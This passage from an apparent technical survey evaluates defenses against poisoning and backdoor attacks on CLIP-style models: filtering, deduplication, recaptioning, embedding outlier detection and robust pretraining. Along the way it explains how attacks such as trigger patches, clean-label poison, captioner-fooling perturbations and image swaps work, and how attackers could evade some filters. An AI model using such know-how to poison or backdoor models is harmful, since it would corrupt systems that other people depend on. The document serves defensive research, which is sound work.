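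They did not test mirroring against poison. An attacker who knows about it could adapt the printed text, so a builder would do better to score both the original and the mirrored image and use the lower score. Removing images that contain text also has a drawback, because models learn to read from them. When Yu and colleagues put 1.6 million pictures containing digits back into their filtered data, accuracy on two digit-recognition tests rose by 18 points.

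A score is also valid only for the image it was computed from. LAION-400M's pairs had already passed a threshold of 0.3 when Carlini and colleagues swapped images in their copy and used it to poison a model. A builder who relies on the scores supplied with CommonPool's index has the same problem. Scoring the images again after download should catch many swaps, because the attacker can't change the caption to fit the new image.

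### Removing duplicates

Targeted poisoning often repeats one image with several different captions, so removing duplicates could weaken it, depending on the rule used. Yu and colleagues first remove near-duplicate images only when their captions are also identical, which leaves these poisoned pairs in place. They later group images with similar embeddings and keep only the best-scoring pair from each group. This should reduce the poisoned pairs to one, though they used the step only to make the data more varied. Removing duplicates can be practical at web scale, as *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (2023) reports doing so for 2 billion pairs with modest resources.

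*Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) tested removing exact duplicates as a defense against poisoning, though in a database that a model searches for answers rather than in training data. The defense kept only one copy of images with the same SHA-256 hash. This greatly weakened an attack that had planted identical copies of an image, but had no effect on a clean-label attack whose images all differed slightly.

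Near-duplicate detection can find cropped or recompressed copies of an image, but it doesn't help against a backdoor whose trigger appears on hundreds of unrelated photographs. Those photographs may still have the same caption. Yu and colleagues also exclude any caption that more than ten images share, which would stop an attacker who reuses one sentence but not one who rewords it.

### Replacing the captions

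If a builder discards every web caption and has a VLM write new ones, the attacker's false captions disappear too. Wu and colleagues argue that dirty-label attacks therefore fail in such pipelines. For example, if an attacker captions a picture of a statue "cat", the VLM replaces that caption with "statue". The argument holds if the VLM describes the image correctly and the builder keeps none of the original captions. Their survey covers image generators, so it doesn't show that builders of CLIP models also replace all their captions.

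Clean-label poison survives recaptioning because its captions were already correct. *Shadowcast* uses a VLM to describe each image and a language model to rephrase the description to stress the desired concept. A model builder's VLM would probably write a similar caption. Nightshade, a tool that lets artists poison their own pictures, also uses correct captions, and its paper reports that replacing them did not stop the attack.

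Replacing captions with machine-generated ones also lets attackers target the captioning model. Wu and colleagues added faint perturbations to images so that VLMs would describe something else, and succeeded for 71% to 93% of images with three widely used open models. The attack also succeeded more than 73% of the time against commercial captioning services from Google and Microsoft. Six of the eight documented image generators that use machine captions rely on publicly available VLMs, which an attacker can study in advance.

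They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 12,500 pairs, including 125 miscaptioned images for each of 25 concepts. When prompted for one of these concepts, the model produced something else 88% to 98% of the time, compared with about 9% for a clean model. A quarter of the training data was poisoned, and all the poisoned images had already fooled the VLM, so the result is weak evidence about rare poison in a web-scale dataset. With only 25 poisoned images per concept, the attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time.

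Simple changes to the images before captioning disrupted most of these perturbations, until Wu and colleagues adapted the attack to withstand them. DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model, worked better but led to worse captions, and better captions were the reason for using a VLM. It also adds a compute-intensive step for every image.

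## Finding poisoned pairs as outliers in embedding space

A builder without a trusted scoring model can train a CLIP model on the suspect data and look for images whose embeddings are outliers. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) showed that standard outlier detection methods work well for this. They score each image by how isolated its embedding is rather than how well the caption fits, so they can also catch poisoned pairs with accurate captions, which a CLIP-score filter tends to miss.

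### Scoring an image by its neighborhood

The procedure has six steps:

1. Train a CLIP model on the whole suspect dataset in the ordinary way.
2. Draw a random batch of 2,048 pairs and compute the embeddings of their images and captions.
3. For each image in the batch, find the $k$ nearest embeddings among all the other images and captions. Huang and colleagues used $k = 16$.
4. Compute an outlier score from the distances.
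5. Repeat this until every image has a score, and remove the pairs with the highest scores.
6. Train a new model from scratch on the remaining pairs.

Comparing each image with the whole dataset would be more exact, but it would take too long for millions of pairs.

The simplest score is the k-distance $d_k(q)$, the distance from an embedding $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbor. A large k-distance means that few other embeddings are nearby. Some subjects are naturally rarer than others, however, so a clean picture of an unusual animal may also have a large k-distance. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) corrects for this by comparing the k-distance of $q$ with those of its neighbors:

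$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here $N_k(q)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbors of $q$. A score near 1 means $q$ is about as isolated as its neighbors, and a higher score means it is more isolated than they are.

As an invented example with $k = 3$, suppose a triggered image has a k-distance of 0.90, and its three neighbors have k-distances of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.45. Its score is

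$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{0.90}{0.50} + \frac{0.90}{0.60} + \frac{0.90}{0.45}\right) = \frac{1.8 + 1.5 + 2.0}{3} \approx 1.77$$

A clean image with a k-distance of 0.50, whose neighbors have k-distances of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.625, gets a score of about 1.02.

Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) adds an exponent:

$$\mathrm{DAO}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \left(\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}\right)^{\ell(o)}$$

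The exponent $\ell(o)$ is the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at $o$, which describes how quickly the number of points within a given radius of $o$ grows as the radius increases. Doubling the radius doubles the number of points if they lie along a line ($\ell = 1$) and quadruples it if they are spread over a plane ($\ell = 2$). Raising the ratio of distances to this power turns it roughly into a ratio of densities. With $\ell = 4$ for every neighbor, the triggered image in the example scores 10.5 and the clean one 1.3. SLOF is the special case in which $\ell = 1$ everywhere.

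### Why rare poison stands out, and when it stops doing so

During training, the model learns to place triggered images near the attacker's captions and away from images with similar content, so the triggered images end up in a separate region of embedding space. If the attacker has poisoned 0.01% of the dataset, a batch of 2,048 contains 0.2 poisoned images on average, so a triggered image is usually the only one in its batch. Its nearest neighbors in the batch are clean images and captions some distance away, which gives it a high outlier score.

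This advantage should disappear when a batch contains many poisoned images, because they become each other's neighbors. Huang and colleagues tested this with a patch trigger at poisoning rates from 0.01% to 10%. They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned pair scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 50%.

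| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images per batch (average) | AUC, k-distance | AUC, SLOF | AUC, DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 102 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 205 | 95.4% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| 10%, with $k = 256$ | 205 | 100% | 99.99% | 99.98% |

With the default $k = 16$, SLOF and DAO do little better than guessing at a 10% poisoning rate, although Huang and colleagues describe their detectors as robust to rates of up to 10%. Raising $k$ to 256 fixes this because the neighborhood then extends beyond the roughly 205 poisoned images. A builder doesn't know the poisoning rate in advance, but could use $k = 256$ from the start, since changing $k$ between 16 and 256 made little difference at low rates.

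The number of poisoned images per batch only partly explains the detection results. At a 1% poisoning rate, a batch already contains more poisoned images than the 16 neighbors used for detection, yet detection was perfect, and at 5% it was still nearly perfect. Triggered images probably also lie farther from each other than clean images with similar content do.

The LID can also be used as a score by itself, but it is unreliable. Its AUC was 99% at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, 70% at 0.1% and below 1% at 1%. An AUC near zero means that the poisoned images have the lowest scores, so removing the highest-scoring images would leave nearly all the poison in the dataset.

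An attacker can't realistically poison 10% of a web-scale dataset, but might poison that share of a small fine-tuning dataset. At web scale, the low poisoning rate helps the defender. If 300 poisoned pairs are enough to backdoor a model trained on billions, two of them will almost never appear in the same batch, so each should look isolated. But the clean images in a batch may also have little in common, and many of them could then look isolated too.

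### Detection results

Huang and colleagues ran their main experiments on the 2.3 million CC3M pairs they could still download. They tested ten attacks separately, training two models on the poisoned data for each. One model used ResNet-50, an older type of network, as its image encoder, and the other used ViT-B/16, a transformer. They ran a rough search for the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack worked well. This was 0.01% for targeted poisoning and for the patch attack on ResNet-50, 0.07% for the clean-label attack, and 0.1% for the others.

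They compared their scores with three existing detectors. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) flags the examples with the lowest training loss, on the theory that models learn backdoors quickly. Cognitive Distillation (CD) searches for the smallest part of an image that still produces the same output from the model. The third is the detection step of SafeCLIP, the training method that Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman proposed in 2024, which separates pairs by how well image and caption match early in training. The results were as follows, in AUC:

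| Attack | SLOF, ViT-B/16 | SLOF, ResNet-50 | CD, ResNet-50 | SafeCLIP's detector, ResNet-50 | ABL, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 96.4% | 99.9% | 97.2% | 83.4% | 27.9% |
| Patch, clean-label | 71.5% | 97.1% | 48.7% | 46.9% | 63.5% |
| Color filter | 97.7% | 99.6% | 98.3% | 46.4% | 61.7% |
| Slight warping | 96.6% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 85.8% | 56.1% |
| Faint overlay | 88.4% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 57.0% | 60.1% |
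| Periodic pattern | 97.3% | 99.7% | 99.1% | 82.2% | 56.9% |
| Trigger made by an image generator | 94.4% | 99.9% | 97.6% | 84.3% | 58.9% |
| Three triggers, one target | 96.6% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 81.0% | 47.3% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 86.2% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 78.1% | 53.2% |
| Targeted poisoning | 98.5% | 99.96% | 99.99% | 81.7% | 55.4% |

On ResNet-50, SLOF exceeded 99% for eight of the ten attacks. ABL did badly, probably because a pair's loss in CLIP training depends on which other pairs are in the batch. CD came close to SLOF except on the clean-label attack, but it took 11 hours to score the dataset, while the neighborhood methods took about 15 minutes.

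The choice of score mattered little on ResNet-50. Isolation forest, a standard method that looks for outliers in the dataset as a whole, also exceeded 99% for eight attacks. The choice mattered more on ViT-B/16. For the faint overlay, plain k-distance reached 99.7%, SLOF 88% and DAO 85%, although DAO has the best theoretical justification. Huang and colleagues suggest using ResNet-50 for detection even if the final model will have a different encoder, but they did not test this because they retrained only ResNet-50 models on the filtered data.

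The clean-label attack was the hardest to detect with both encoders. Its trigger appeared only on images whose captions already mentioned the attacker's target, bananas, so the poisoned images already belonged near other banana images. On ViT-B/16 the attack succeeded only 19% of the time, and a trigger that the model has hardly learned can't move an image far. On ResNet-50 it succeeded 95% of the time, and the detection AUC was 97.1%, compared with 99.9% for the ordinary patch. That small gap has a large effect on filtering. To catch 95% of the poison, SLOF would have to discard 11.2% of the clean pairs under the clean-label attack, but only 0.25% under the ordinary patch.

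SLOF's advantage persisted on Conceptual 12M and on RedCaps, a collection of images and captions from Reddit. On Conceptual 12M, SLOF's AUC remained above 99% for most attacks. For the clean-label attack, it fell to about 90% on Conceptual 12M and 89% on RedCaps, and for the ordinary patch it was 94% on RedCaps. A dataset of 2 billion pairs is more than 160 times as large as Conceptual 12M.

### Removing a tenth of the data

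Even with a good ranking, a builder must decide how many pairs to remove. For nine of the attacks, Huang and colleagues removed a fixed share, the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores, and trained new ResNet-50 models on the rest. ASR fell below 1% for seven of the attacks but was still 9.6% for the color filter and 15% for the attack with several targets. When they added a training objective that also compares images with similar images, these two rates fell to 0.3% and 0.2%.

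Clean accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point. It started at only about 17% because the dataset was small, so the experiment can't show how much accuracy a strong model would lose. For the ordinary patch, removing 1% of the data was enough.

Nearly everything that such a filter removes is clean. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, 2.3 million pairs contain 230 poisoned ones, and removing 10% discards 230,000 pairs. Even if the filter catches all the poison, 999 of every 1,000 discarded pairs are clean. The ratio depends on how many pairs the attacker needs in a larger dataset:

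| | 2.3 million pairs, 0.01% poisoned | 2 billion pairs, 0.01% poisoned | 2 billion pairs, 300 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pairs | 230 | 200,000 | 300 |
| Pairs discarded at 10% | 230,000 | 200 million | 200 million |
| Discarded pairs per poisoned pair, at best | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 670,000 |

A stricter threshold improves the ratio, but the filter still discards far more clean pairs than poisoned ones. For the ordinary patch on CC3M, catching 95% of the poison with SLOF means discarding about 5,700 clean pairs along with 218 poisoned ones. For the clean-label attack, which used about 1,600 poisoned pairs, it means discarding nearly 260,000 clean pairs and still missing about 80 poisoned ones. As with the CLIP score, a builder can't find this threshold in practice.

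The filter can therefore help clean a dataset, but it provides almost no evidence that someone has attacked it. A high score doesn't justify accusing an image's owner, and people can't inspect 200 million discarded pairs. Huang and colleagues checked accuracy on seven image datasets, but not whether the filter removes more pictures of some groups of people than of others. Because it flags isolated images, it could well discard pictures of subjects that are already rare.

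### What detection costs

Scoring the 2.3 million pairs took about 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, or one GPU-hour. But the method first requires a model trained on the suspect data, which took about 100 GPU-hours, and the builder has to train again afterward. The total is about 200 GPU-hours, compared with 100 for training on the data once.

If scoring time grows in proportion to the data, 2 billion pairs would need about 870 GPU-hours, or nine days on the same four GPUs. That is far less than the 74,000 GPU-hours of OpenAI's shorter run. The obstacle is having to train a web-scale model and then discard it. A smaller detection model would need less compute, but it must still learn the trigger, and Carlini and Terzis found that very small models do not always learn one. Training the detection model on a sample of the data is riskier, because a 1% sample of CC3M would contain about two of the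 230 poisoned pairs, probably too few for the model to learn from.

### An unplanned backdoor in CC3M

Huang and colleagues also ranked the original CC3M images, without any planted poison, by DAO score. Many of the highest-scoring images were notices that an image was no longer available, which websites had served in place of the original photographs. The captions still described the missing photographs. Such useless pairs help explain why removing 10% of the dataset did so little harm.

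They also found 798 very similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon", making up about 0.03% of the data. That is more than the 300 pairs in Carlini and Terzis's patch backdoor. A model can learn such an association without anyone having planned an attack. Yu and colleagues' limit of ten images per caption would have removed the cakes as well.

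To test whether models had learned the cake as a trigger, Huang and colleagues used trigger inversion, which uses optimization to find an input pattern that behaves like a trigger. They looked for a pattern that would make any image match the cake caption. When they added this pattern to ImageNet test images, it succeeded 92.4% of the time on their own CC3M model and 98.9% of the time on a public ResNet-50 model trained on Conceptual 12M, from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP.

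Optimization can sometimes find a pattern that fools a model even if the training data contained no trigger. As a control, Huang and colleagues searched for a pattern that would make images match "a photo of great white shark". Two attempts had success rates of 45% and 13%. This supports their conclusion that the cake is a real backdoor, but the comparison was not quite fair because they started the search for the cake pattern from a picture of the cake and the searches for the shark pattern from random values. They also tried only one control class. Pasting the original cake pictures onto other images would be a more direct test.

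### Detecting poison without training on it first

Two detectors published in 2026 use existing encoders instead of training a model on the suspect data. This avoids the first training run but again requires a scoring model that the builder trusts.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, combine image-caption mismatch with the similarity of the attacker's captions to each other. Their detector, CASCADE, uses a captioning model to turn each image embedding $z^I$ into the text embedding $\hat z^T$ that a fitting caption should have. It then compares the expected match with the actual one:

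$$\Delta = \left|\langle z^I, \hat z^T\rangle - \langle z^I, z^T\rangle\right|$$

CASCADE accepts pairs that clearly belong to the group with low $\Delta$ and treats the 100 pairs with the highest $\Delta$ as probable poison. It then flags the remaining pairs whose captions are similar to those 100 captions. If an attacker wants triggered images classified as bananas, the poisoned captions will mostly be about bananas, so the captions of a few obvious cases can help identify the rest.

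A statistical procedure called conformal prediction sets the similarity cutoff. The builder chooses the share $\varepsilon$ of poisoned pairs that this second stage may miss, for example 5%, and the procedure guarantees that limit in expectation. But the guarantee assumes that the 100 suspects are a representative sample of the poison, when they are the most extreme cases, and between 2% and 8% of them were clean in the tests. In a dataset without poison, CASCADE would still select 100 suspects.

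Chen and colleagues tested CASCADE on CC3M against nine attacks at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. CASCADE had to flag an average of 5.8% of the clean pairs to catch every poisoned pair, compared with 7.9% for DAO. Detection added only 12 minutes. Training on the pairs it kept lowered the average attack success rate from 80% to 0.12% and clean accuracy from 58.9% to 58.2%. The high accuracy suggests that Chen and colleagues continued training an existing CLIP model, whereas Huang and colleagues trained theirs from scratch.

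The comparison with DAO is doubtful. Chen and colleagues report that DAO caught all the poison with the faint overlay while flagging 3.3% of the clean pairs. That would require an AUC of at least 96.7%, but they give its AUC as 84.5%. Four of their nine false-positive rates for SafeCLIP's detector are identical to figures from Huang and colleagues, who used lower poisoning rates and measured false positives when catching 95% of the poison, not all of it. The lowest poisoning rate Chen and colleagues report for CASCADE is 0.3%, which is 30 times the rate at which Huang and colleagues detected the patch.

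TraceGuard, the filter that Li and colleagues propose, looks for relationships among many pairs. One of its six features is the average similarity between a pair's caption and the captions of the $k$ images most similar to its own:

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(i)} \langle z_i^T, z_j^T\rangle$$

Here $N_k(i)$ is the set of the $k = 10$ nearest neighbors of image $i$ among the images. A picture of a deer captioned as a truck gets a low value because similar pictures have captions about deer. Other features measure whether a phrase recurs across the dataset and whether removing a phrase would make a caption fit its neighborhood better. TraceGuard ranks the pairs by several combinations of these features, looks for pairs near the top of more than one ranking, and uses the data to determine how many to remove.

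Across the 19 attacks in Li and colleagues' comparison, the method removed 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones. It caught nearly all the poison in three attacks that a CLIP-score threshold mostly missed: C² Attack, BadCLIP++ and the text-guided backdoor. The same comparison includes a detector labeled Detect-CLIP, apparently the one by Huang and colleagues, which removed only 7% of the poison on average and 5% for the ordinary patch. This contradicts the near-perfect results on CC3M. The small datasets in the comparison may partly explain this, since this kind of detector needs a model that has learned the trigger.

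TraceGuard also has trouble detecting rare poison. When Li and colleagues varied the poisoning rate of BadCLIP++, TraceGuard missed the poison at all four rates they tried below 5%. In datasets without poison, it removed 5% to 10% of the pairs when they came from a single source and 20% when they came from several, as web data does. Its running time grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset in Li and colleagues' tests, which went up to about 600,000 pairs.

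## Changing pretraining so that poisoned pairs are not learned

Some poisoned pairs get through every filter, but a builder who controls the training run can also change how the model learns from the pairs that remain. A poisoned pair does harm only if training draws its image and caption together. A training method can prevent this by giving the image a different caption or by keeping the pair out of the CLIP loss. In September 2026, Li and colleagues listed four such methods for CLIP-style models: RoCLIP, SafeCLIP, OTCCLIP and Semantic Shield. Researchers have compared the first three with one another.

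### RoCLIP: borrowing captions from a pool

Yang and colleagues introduced RoCLIP in 2023. In some of its passes over the data, it ignores each image's own caption and uses the closest one from a changing pool of other captions:

1. Fill the pool with random caption embeddings. Its size is about 2% of the number of training pairs.
2. Alter every image and caption slightly before using it, for example by cropping, recoloring or blurring the image and by replacing or deleting words in the caption.
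3. In two of every three passes, train on the altered pairs with the ordinary CLIP loss.
4. In every third pass, find the caption embedding in the pool $P$ that is nearest to each image embedding $z_j^I$:

$$z_{nn(j)}^T = \arg\min_{p \in P} \lVert z_j^I - p \rVert$$

5. Train with the CLIP loss as before, but with $z_{nn(j)}^T$ in place of the image's own caption $z_j^T$.
6. Add the batch's captions to the pool, discard the oldest ones and continue with the next batch.

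The interval between matching passes, $K$, is 3 here. Yang and colleagues lowered it to 2 against stronger attacks.

Suppose an attacker captions a photograph of a deer as a truck. Because clean pairs reinforce each other, deer images soon move toward deer captions. The poisoned photograph looks like the other deer pictures, so its nearest caption in the pool is unlikely to be about trucks, and the matching pass pushes it toward that caption instead. The next ordinary pass pushes it toward trucks again, but the model learns the false pairing only if it is trained on it consistently. Matching disrupts clean images less, because a large pool usually contains a caption much like the original. When Yang and colleagues tested this with 15 poisoned pairs that combined a deer image with truck captions, most clean images got captions of the right category and the deer did not get captions about trucks.

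Yang and colleagues also tested the simpler idea of training the model for one pass and then dropping the pairs whose image and text match badly. With 0.01% of the data poisoned, a threshold that caught 95% of the poison would also have discarded 88% of the clean pairs.

The main RoCLIP experiment used a million pairs from CC3M. For targeted poisoning, the researchers gave 16 photographs 50 false captions each. The model trained the ordinary way misclassified 15 of the 16 as the attacker intended (93.75%), and the model trained with RoCLIP misclassified two (12.5%). For the backdoor, they planted 150 images with a patch, and RoCLIP reduced the attack success rate from 78% to 0%. With $K = 2$, RoCLIP kept the success rate of targeted poisoning at 12.5% even when poisoned pairs made up 1% of the data.

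The pool is only partly responsible for these results. In a smaller test with 100,000 pairs, Yang and colleagues tried the pool and the alterations separately. They measured accuracy with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's image embeddings, on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10:

| Training | ASR, targeted | ASR, backdoor | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 75% | 42.3% | 62.1% |
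| Alterations only | 12.5% | 0.3% | 72.9% |
| Pool only | 0% | 0.7% | 60.1% |
| Both (RoCLIP) | 0% | 0% | 67.1% |

Altering the images and captions alone stopped nearly all of the backdoor and raised accuracy. The pool lowered accuracy and clearly helped only against targeted poisoning. Strong alterations are therefore a sensible first step, since they take little compute and improve the model anyway. Later comparisons of these methods use ordinary CLIP without these alterations as the baseline, so they probably overstate how much the more elaborate steps contribute.

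### SafeCLIP: learning first from pairs that match well

The same group's 2024 method, SafeCLIP, keeps suspicious pairs away from the CLIP loss and lets them in gradually. It begins with single-modality training, in which the image encoder learns from images alone and the text encoder from captions alone. The usual form of this training makes two altered copies of the same image similar to each other and different from other images. Yang and colleagues use a variant that first replaces an embedding $z_i$ with its nearest neighbor $\mathrm{NN}(z_i)$ from a pool of the same kind:

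$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{single}} = -\log\frac{\exp(\langle \mathrm{NN}(z_i), z_i^+\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle \mathrm{NN}(z_i), z_k^+\rangle/\tau)}$$

Here $z_i^+$ is the embedding of an altered copy of item $i$. The loss groups deer pictures with deer pictures and truck captions with truck captions, but it never matches images with captions, so a false caption has no effect yet. The neighbor pool is meant to keep images that share a trigger from forming a tight group.

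The whole method works as follows:

1. Train both encoders separately for five passes with the single-modality loss.
2. Make one pass over all pairs with the CLIP loss at a hundredth of the normal learning rate. This links large groups, such as deer pictures and deer captions, but changes the model too little to link a single false pair.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair and fit a Gaussian mixture, the sum of two bell curves, to the distribution. A pair is "safe" if it belongs to the upper curve with a probability above 0.9, and "risky" otherwise.
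4. Train with the CLIP loss on altered copies of the safe pairs and with the single-modality loss on the risky ones.
5. After each pass, compute the similarities again and enlarge the safe set by 1% of the dataset.

On CC3M, the first safe set contained 18% of the pairs. On a one-million-pair subset of CC3M, it contained 11%, and the share of poisoned pairs fell from 0.05% in the full dataset to 0.0004% in the safe set. This separation is good enough to choose a small set of clean pairs, but Huang and colleagues found that it ranks the whole dataset less accurately than outlier scores do.

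The number of slow passes in step 2 matters. With none, 12% of the poisoned pairs ended up in the safe set, because the model had not yet aligned images with captions. With one pass, 0.09% did, and with two, 6.8%. No attack succeeded on any of three datasets when the learning rate was raised tenfold. Lowering the cutoff from 0.9 to 0.5 made the safe set from a million pairs four times as large, but made its share of poisoned pairs 17 times as high.

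Yang and colleagues tested SafeCLIP on all of CC3M, with about 1,500 poisoned pairs (0.05%) for targeted poisoning and the patch, and about 4,500 (0.15%) for the other backdoors:

| Attack on CC3M | ASR, ordinary CLIP | ASR, SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | 93.75% | 0% |
| Patch | 100% | 0% |
| Patch, clean-label | 58.3% | 0% |
| Faint overlay | 100% | 0.3% |
| Slight warping | 96% | 0% |

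On two smaller datasets of carefully captioned photographs, the faint overlay still succeeded 2% and 5% of the time. The targeted attacks again used only 16 photographs, so the 0% success rate for targeted poisoning is less certain than the figures for backdoors. With no successes in 16 attempts, the true rate could be as high as 17% (at 95% confidence).

### Why single-modality losses alone do not help

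Since SafeCLIP relies on single-modality training, a builder might hope to get the same protection by adding such losses to ordinary CLIP training. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, tried this as a comparison for their own method, which uses the same losses to repair a finished model with clean data. They trained on CC3M with 1,500 poisoned pairs and "banana" as the attacker's class:

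| Attack | ASR, CLIP loss only | ASR, losses added | CA, CLIP loss only | CA, losses added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.94% | 90.72% | 19.1% | 16.6% |
| Faint overlay | 99.45% | 99.16% | 18.3% | 18.5% |
| Slight warping | 99.17% | 88.42% | 18.8% | 16.9% |
| Patch, clean-label | 83.58% | 0.01% | 19.3% | 18.5% |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that the model still relies on the link between the trigger and the attacker's caption. Their added losses push the model to learn what images look like independently of captions, but the CLIP loss still trains it to match the image and caption in every poisoned pair. The same losses work on clean data because it has no poisoned pairs to reinforce the false link.

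Yang and colleagues argue in the SafeCLIP paper that the added losses can even make an attack stronger. Single-modality training groups images that share features, so it can group hundreds of otherwise unrelated images that share a trigger. It also groups the attacker's captions, which all describe the same class. The CLIP loss then only has to connect two compact groups, which is easier than connecting hundreds of scattered images with their captions one by one.

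This is a plausible reason for the failure, but the evidence does not show that the added losses make attacks stronger. Yang and colleagues refer to a test in their RoCLIP paper, where they trained on 100,000 pairs, 165 of them poisoned, with and without the added losses. The backdoor succeeded 49% of the time in both cases, and the success rate of targeted poisoning fell from 75% to 25% with the added losses. Bansal and colleagues' results don't show an increase either. SafeCLIP's own tests do support the point about grouping, since 12.5% to 25% of targeted attacks succeeded without the neighbor pool, which is meant to prevent tight groups.

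The clean-label result is the exception in the table. Better image features may help the model match these images by the banana alone, though Bansal and colleagues did not test this explanation.

A larger experiment confirms that a backdoor triggered by an ordinary patch survives single-modality losses. In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) trained models on 6 million pairs from Conceptual 12M, 3,000 of them poisoned. ASR exceeded 99% with and without the losses, and adding them made the backdoor harder to remove afterward. Builders often add these losses because they tend to raise accuracy, but they are not a reliable defense unless, as in SafeCLIP, something also keeps the poisoned pairs out of the CLIP loss.

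### OTCCLIP: comparing image regions with words

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP both compare one embedding for the whole image with one for the whole caption, which can hide a partial mismatch. If a picture shows a dog on a lawn and the caption describes a truck on a lawn, the lawn alone makes the two embeddings somewhat similar. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* proposes OTCCLIP, which keeps RoCLIP's caption pool but compares image regions with individual words or word fragments.

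It does so with optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move a quantity from one set of places to another. Each of the image's $n$ regions holds an equal share of a total of 1, and each of the caption's $m$ words must receive an equal share. Moving a unit from region $u$ to word $v$ costs $C_{uv}$, which is 1 minus their similarity. The distance between image and caption is the lowest total cost:

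$$\min_{T \ge 0} \sum_{u=1}^{n}\sum_{v=1}^{m} T_{uv}\,C_{uv} \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_{v} T_{uv} = \tfrac{1}{n}, \quad \sum_{u} T_{uv} = \tfrac{1}{m}$$

In an invented example, an image has two regions, dog and grass. For a caption with the words "dog" and "lawn", the best plan matches the dog region to "dog" at a cost of 0.2 per unit and the grass region to "lawn" at 0.3, for a total of $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.25$. If the caption has "truck" instead of "dog", the dog region has no close match. Its cost rises to 0.9 per unit and the total to 0.6, even though the grass region still matches "lawn" as well as before.

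Solving this exactly would take too long, so OTCCLIP uses Sinkhorn's algorithm, which approximates the solution by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of $T$. In every second pass, OTCCLIP assigns each image the caption with the smallest transport distance to it from a pool of 10,000. Two further losses use the same kind of distance. One pulls each image's regions toward the matching words of its caption, and the other preserves the relationships among regions within an image and among words within a caption.

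The OTCCLIP paper compares all three methods on a million CC3M pairs, with more poison than the earlier papers used. It gives the targeted poisoning rate as 0.05% in one sentence and 0.5% in another. The backdoor rate on this dataset is 0.5%, or 5,000 pairs.

| Attack on a million pairs | Ordinary CLIP | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | OTCCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | 93.75% | 56.25% | 6.25% | 0% |
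| Patch | 93.25% | 11.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch, clean-label | 71.0% | 5.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Faint overlay | 99.3% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| Slight warping | 97.4% | 26.3% | 3.4% | 0% |

On a smaller dataset of 80,000 photographs, one targeted attack against OTCCLIP succeeded (6.25%), compared with 25% for SafeCLIP. Replacing optimal transport with ordinary CLIP matching, while keeping the other losses, raised the ASR for targeted poisoning on the million pairs from 0% to 12.5%, or two of the 16 target photographs.

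RoCLIP does much worse here than in the SafeCLIP paper, where it stopped all five attacks on the same number of pairs at poisoning rates of 0.05% and 0.15%. The higher poisoning rate here is the most likely reason. All the results in the comparison come from the groups that proposed these methods, and each new method did best in its own paper.

### What the methods cost in accuracy

The three papers also measured accuracy on ten image datasets, including ImageNet. The averages below follow from the individual results they report:

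| Zero-shot accuracy | Ordinary CLIP | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | OTCCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1 million pairs | 9.6% | 6.6% | 9.9% | 10.5% |
| Average of ten, 1 million pairs | 10.4% | 9.3% | 11.7% | 13.1% |
| ImageNet, CC3M | 19.4% | 5.8% | 18.2% | not tested |
| Average of ten, CC3M | 17.6% | 7.9% | 18.6% | not tested |

On CC3M, RoCLIP reaches less than a third of ordinary CLIP's ImageNet accuracy. Part of the gap comes from the settings. Yang and colleagues matched captions every second pass instead of every third, and they stopped RoCLIP after 24 passes, compared with 48 for the other models, because longer training made attacks more likely to succeed. In the original experiment on a million pairs, RoCLIP raised linear-probe accuracy by up to about 12 points, but the ablation suggests that this gain came from the alterations.

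SafeCLIP lowers accuracy by about one point on ImageNet but not on average. OTCCLIP appears to improve accuracy, but its advantage is uncertain because the OTCCLIP paper's figures for ordinary CLIP, RoCLIP and SafeCLIP are identical to those in the two earlier papers, which used different poisoning rates and numbers of passes. As with the outlier filter, we can't infer from models this weak how much accuracy a strong model would lose.

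### Poison that fits its caption, and poison in larger amounts

All three methods assume that poisoned images and captions start out dissimilar. An attacker can make this less true by choosing related classes, such as dogs and cats. Yang and colleagues tried eight such pairs, including bees and butterflies, and report that RoCLIP still worked. Choosing related classes also restricts which images an attacker can target.

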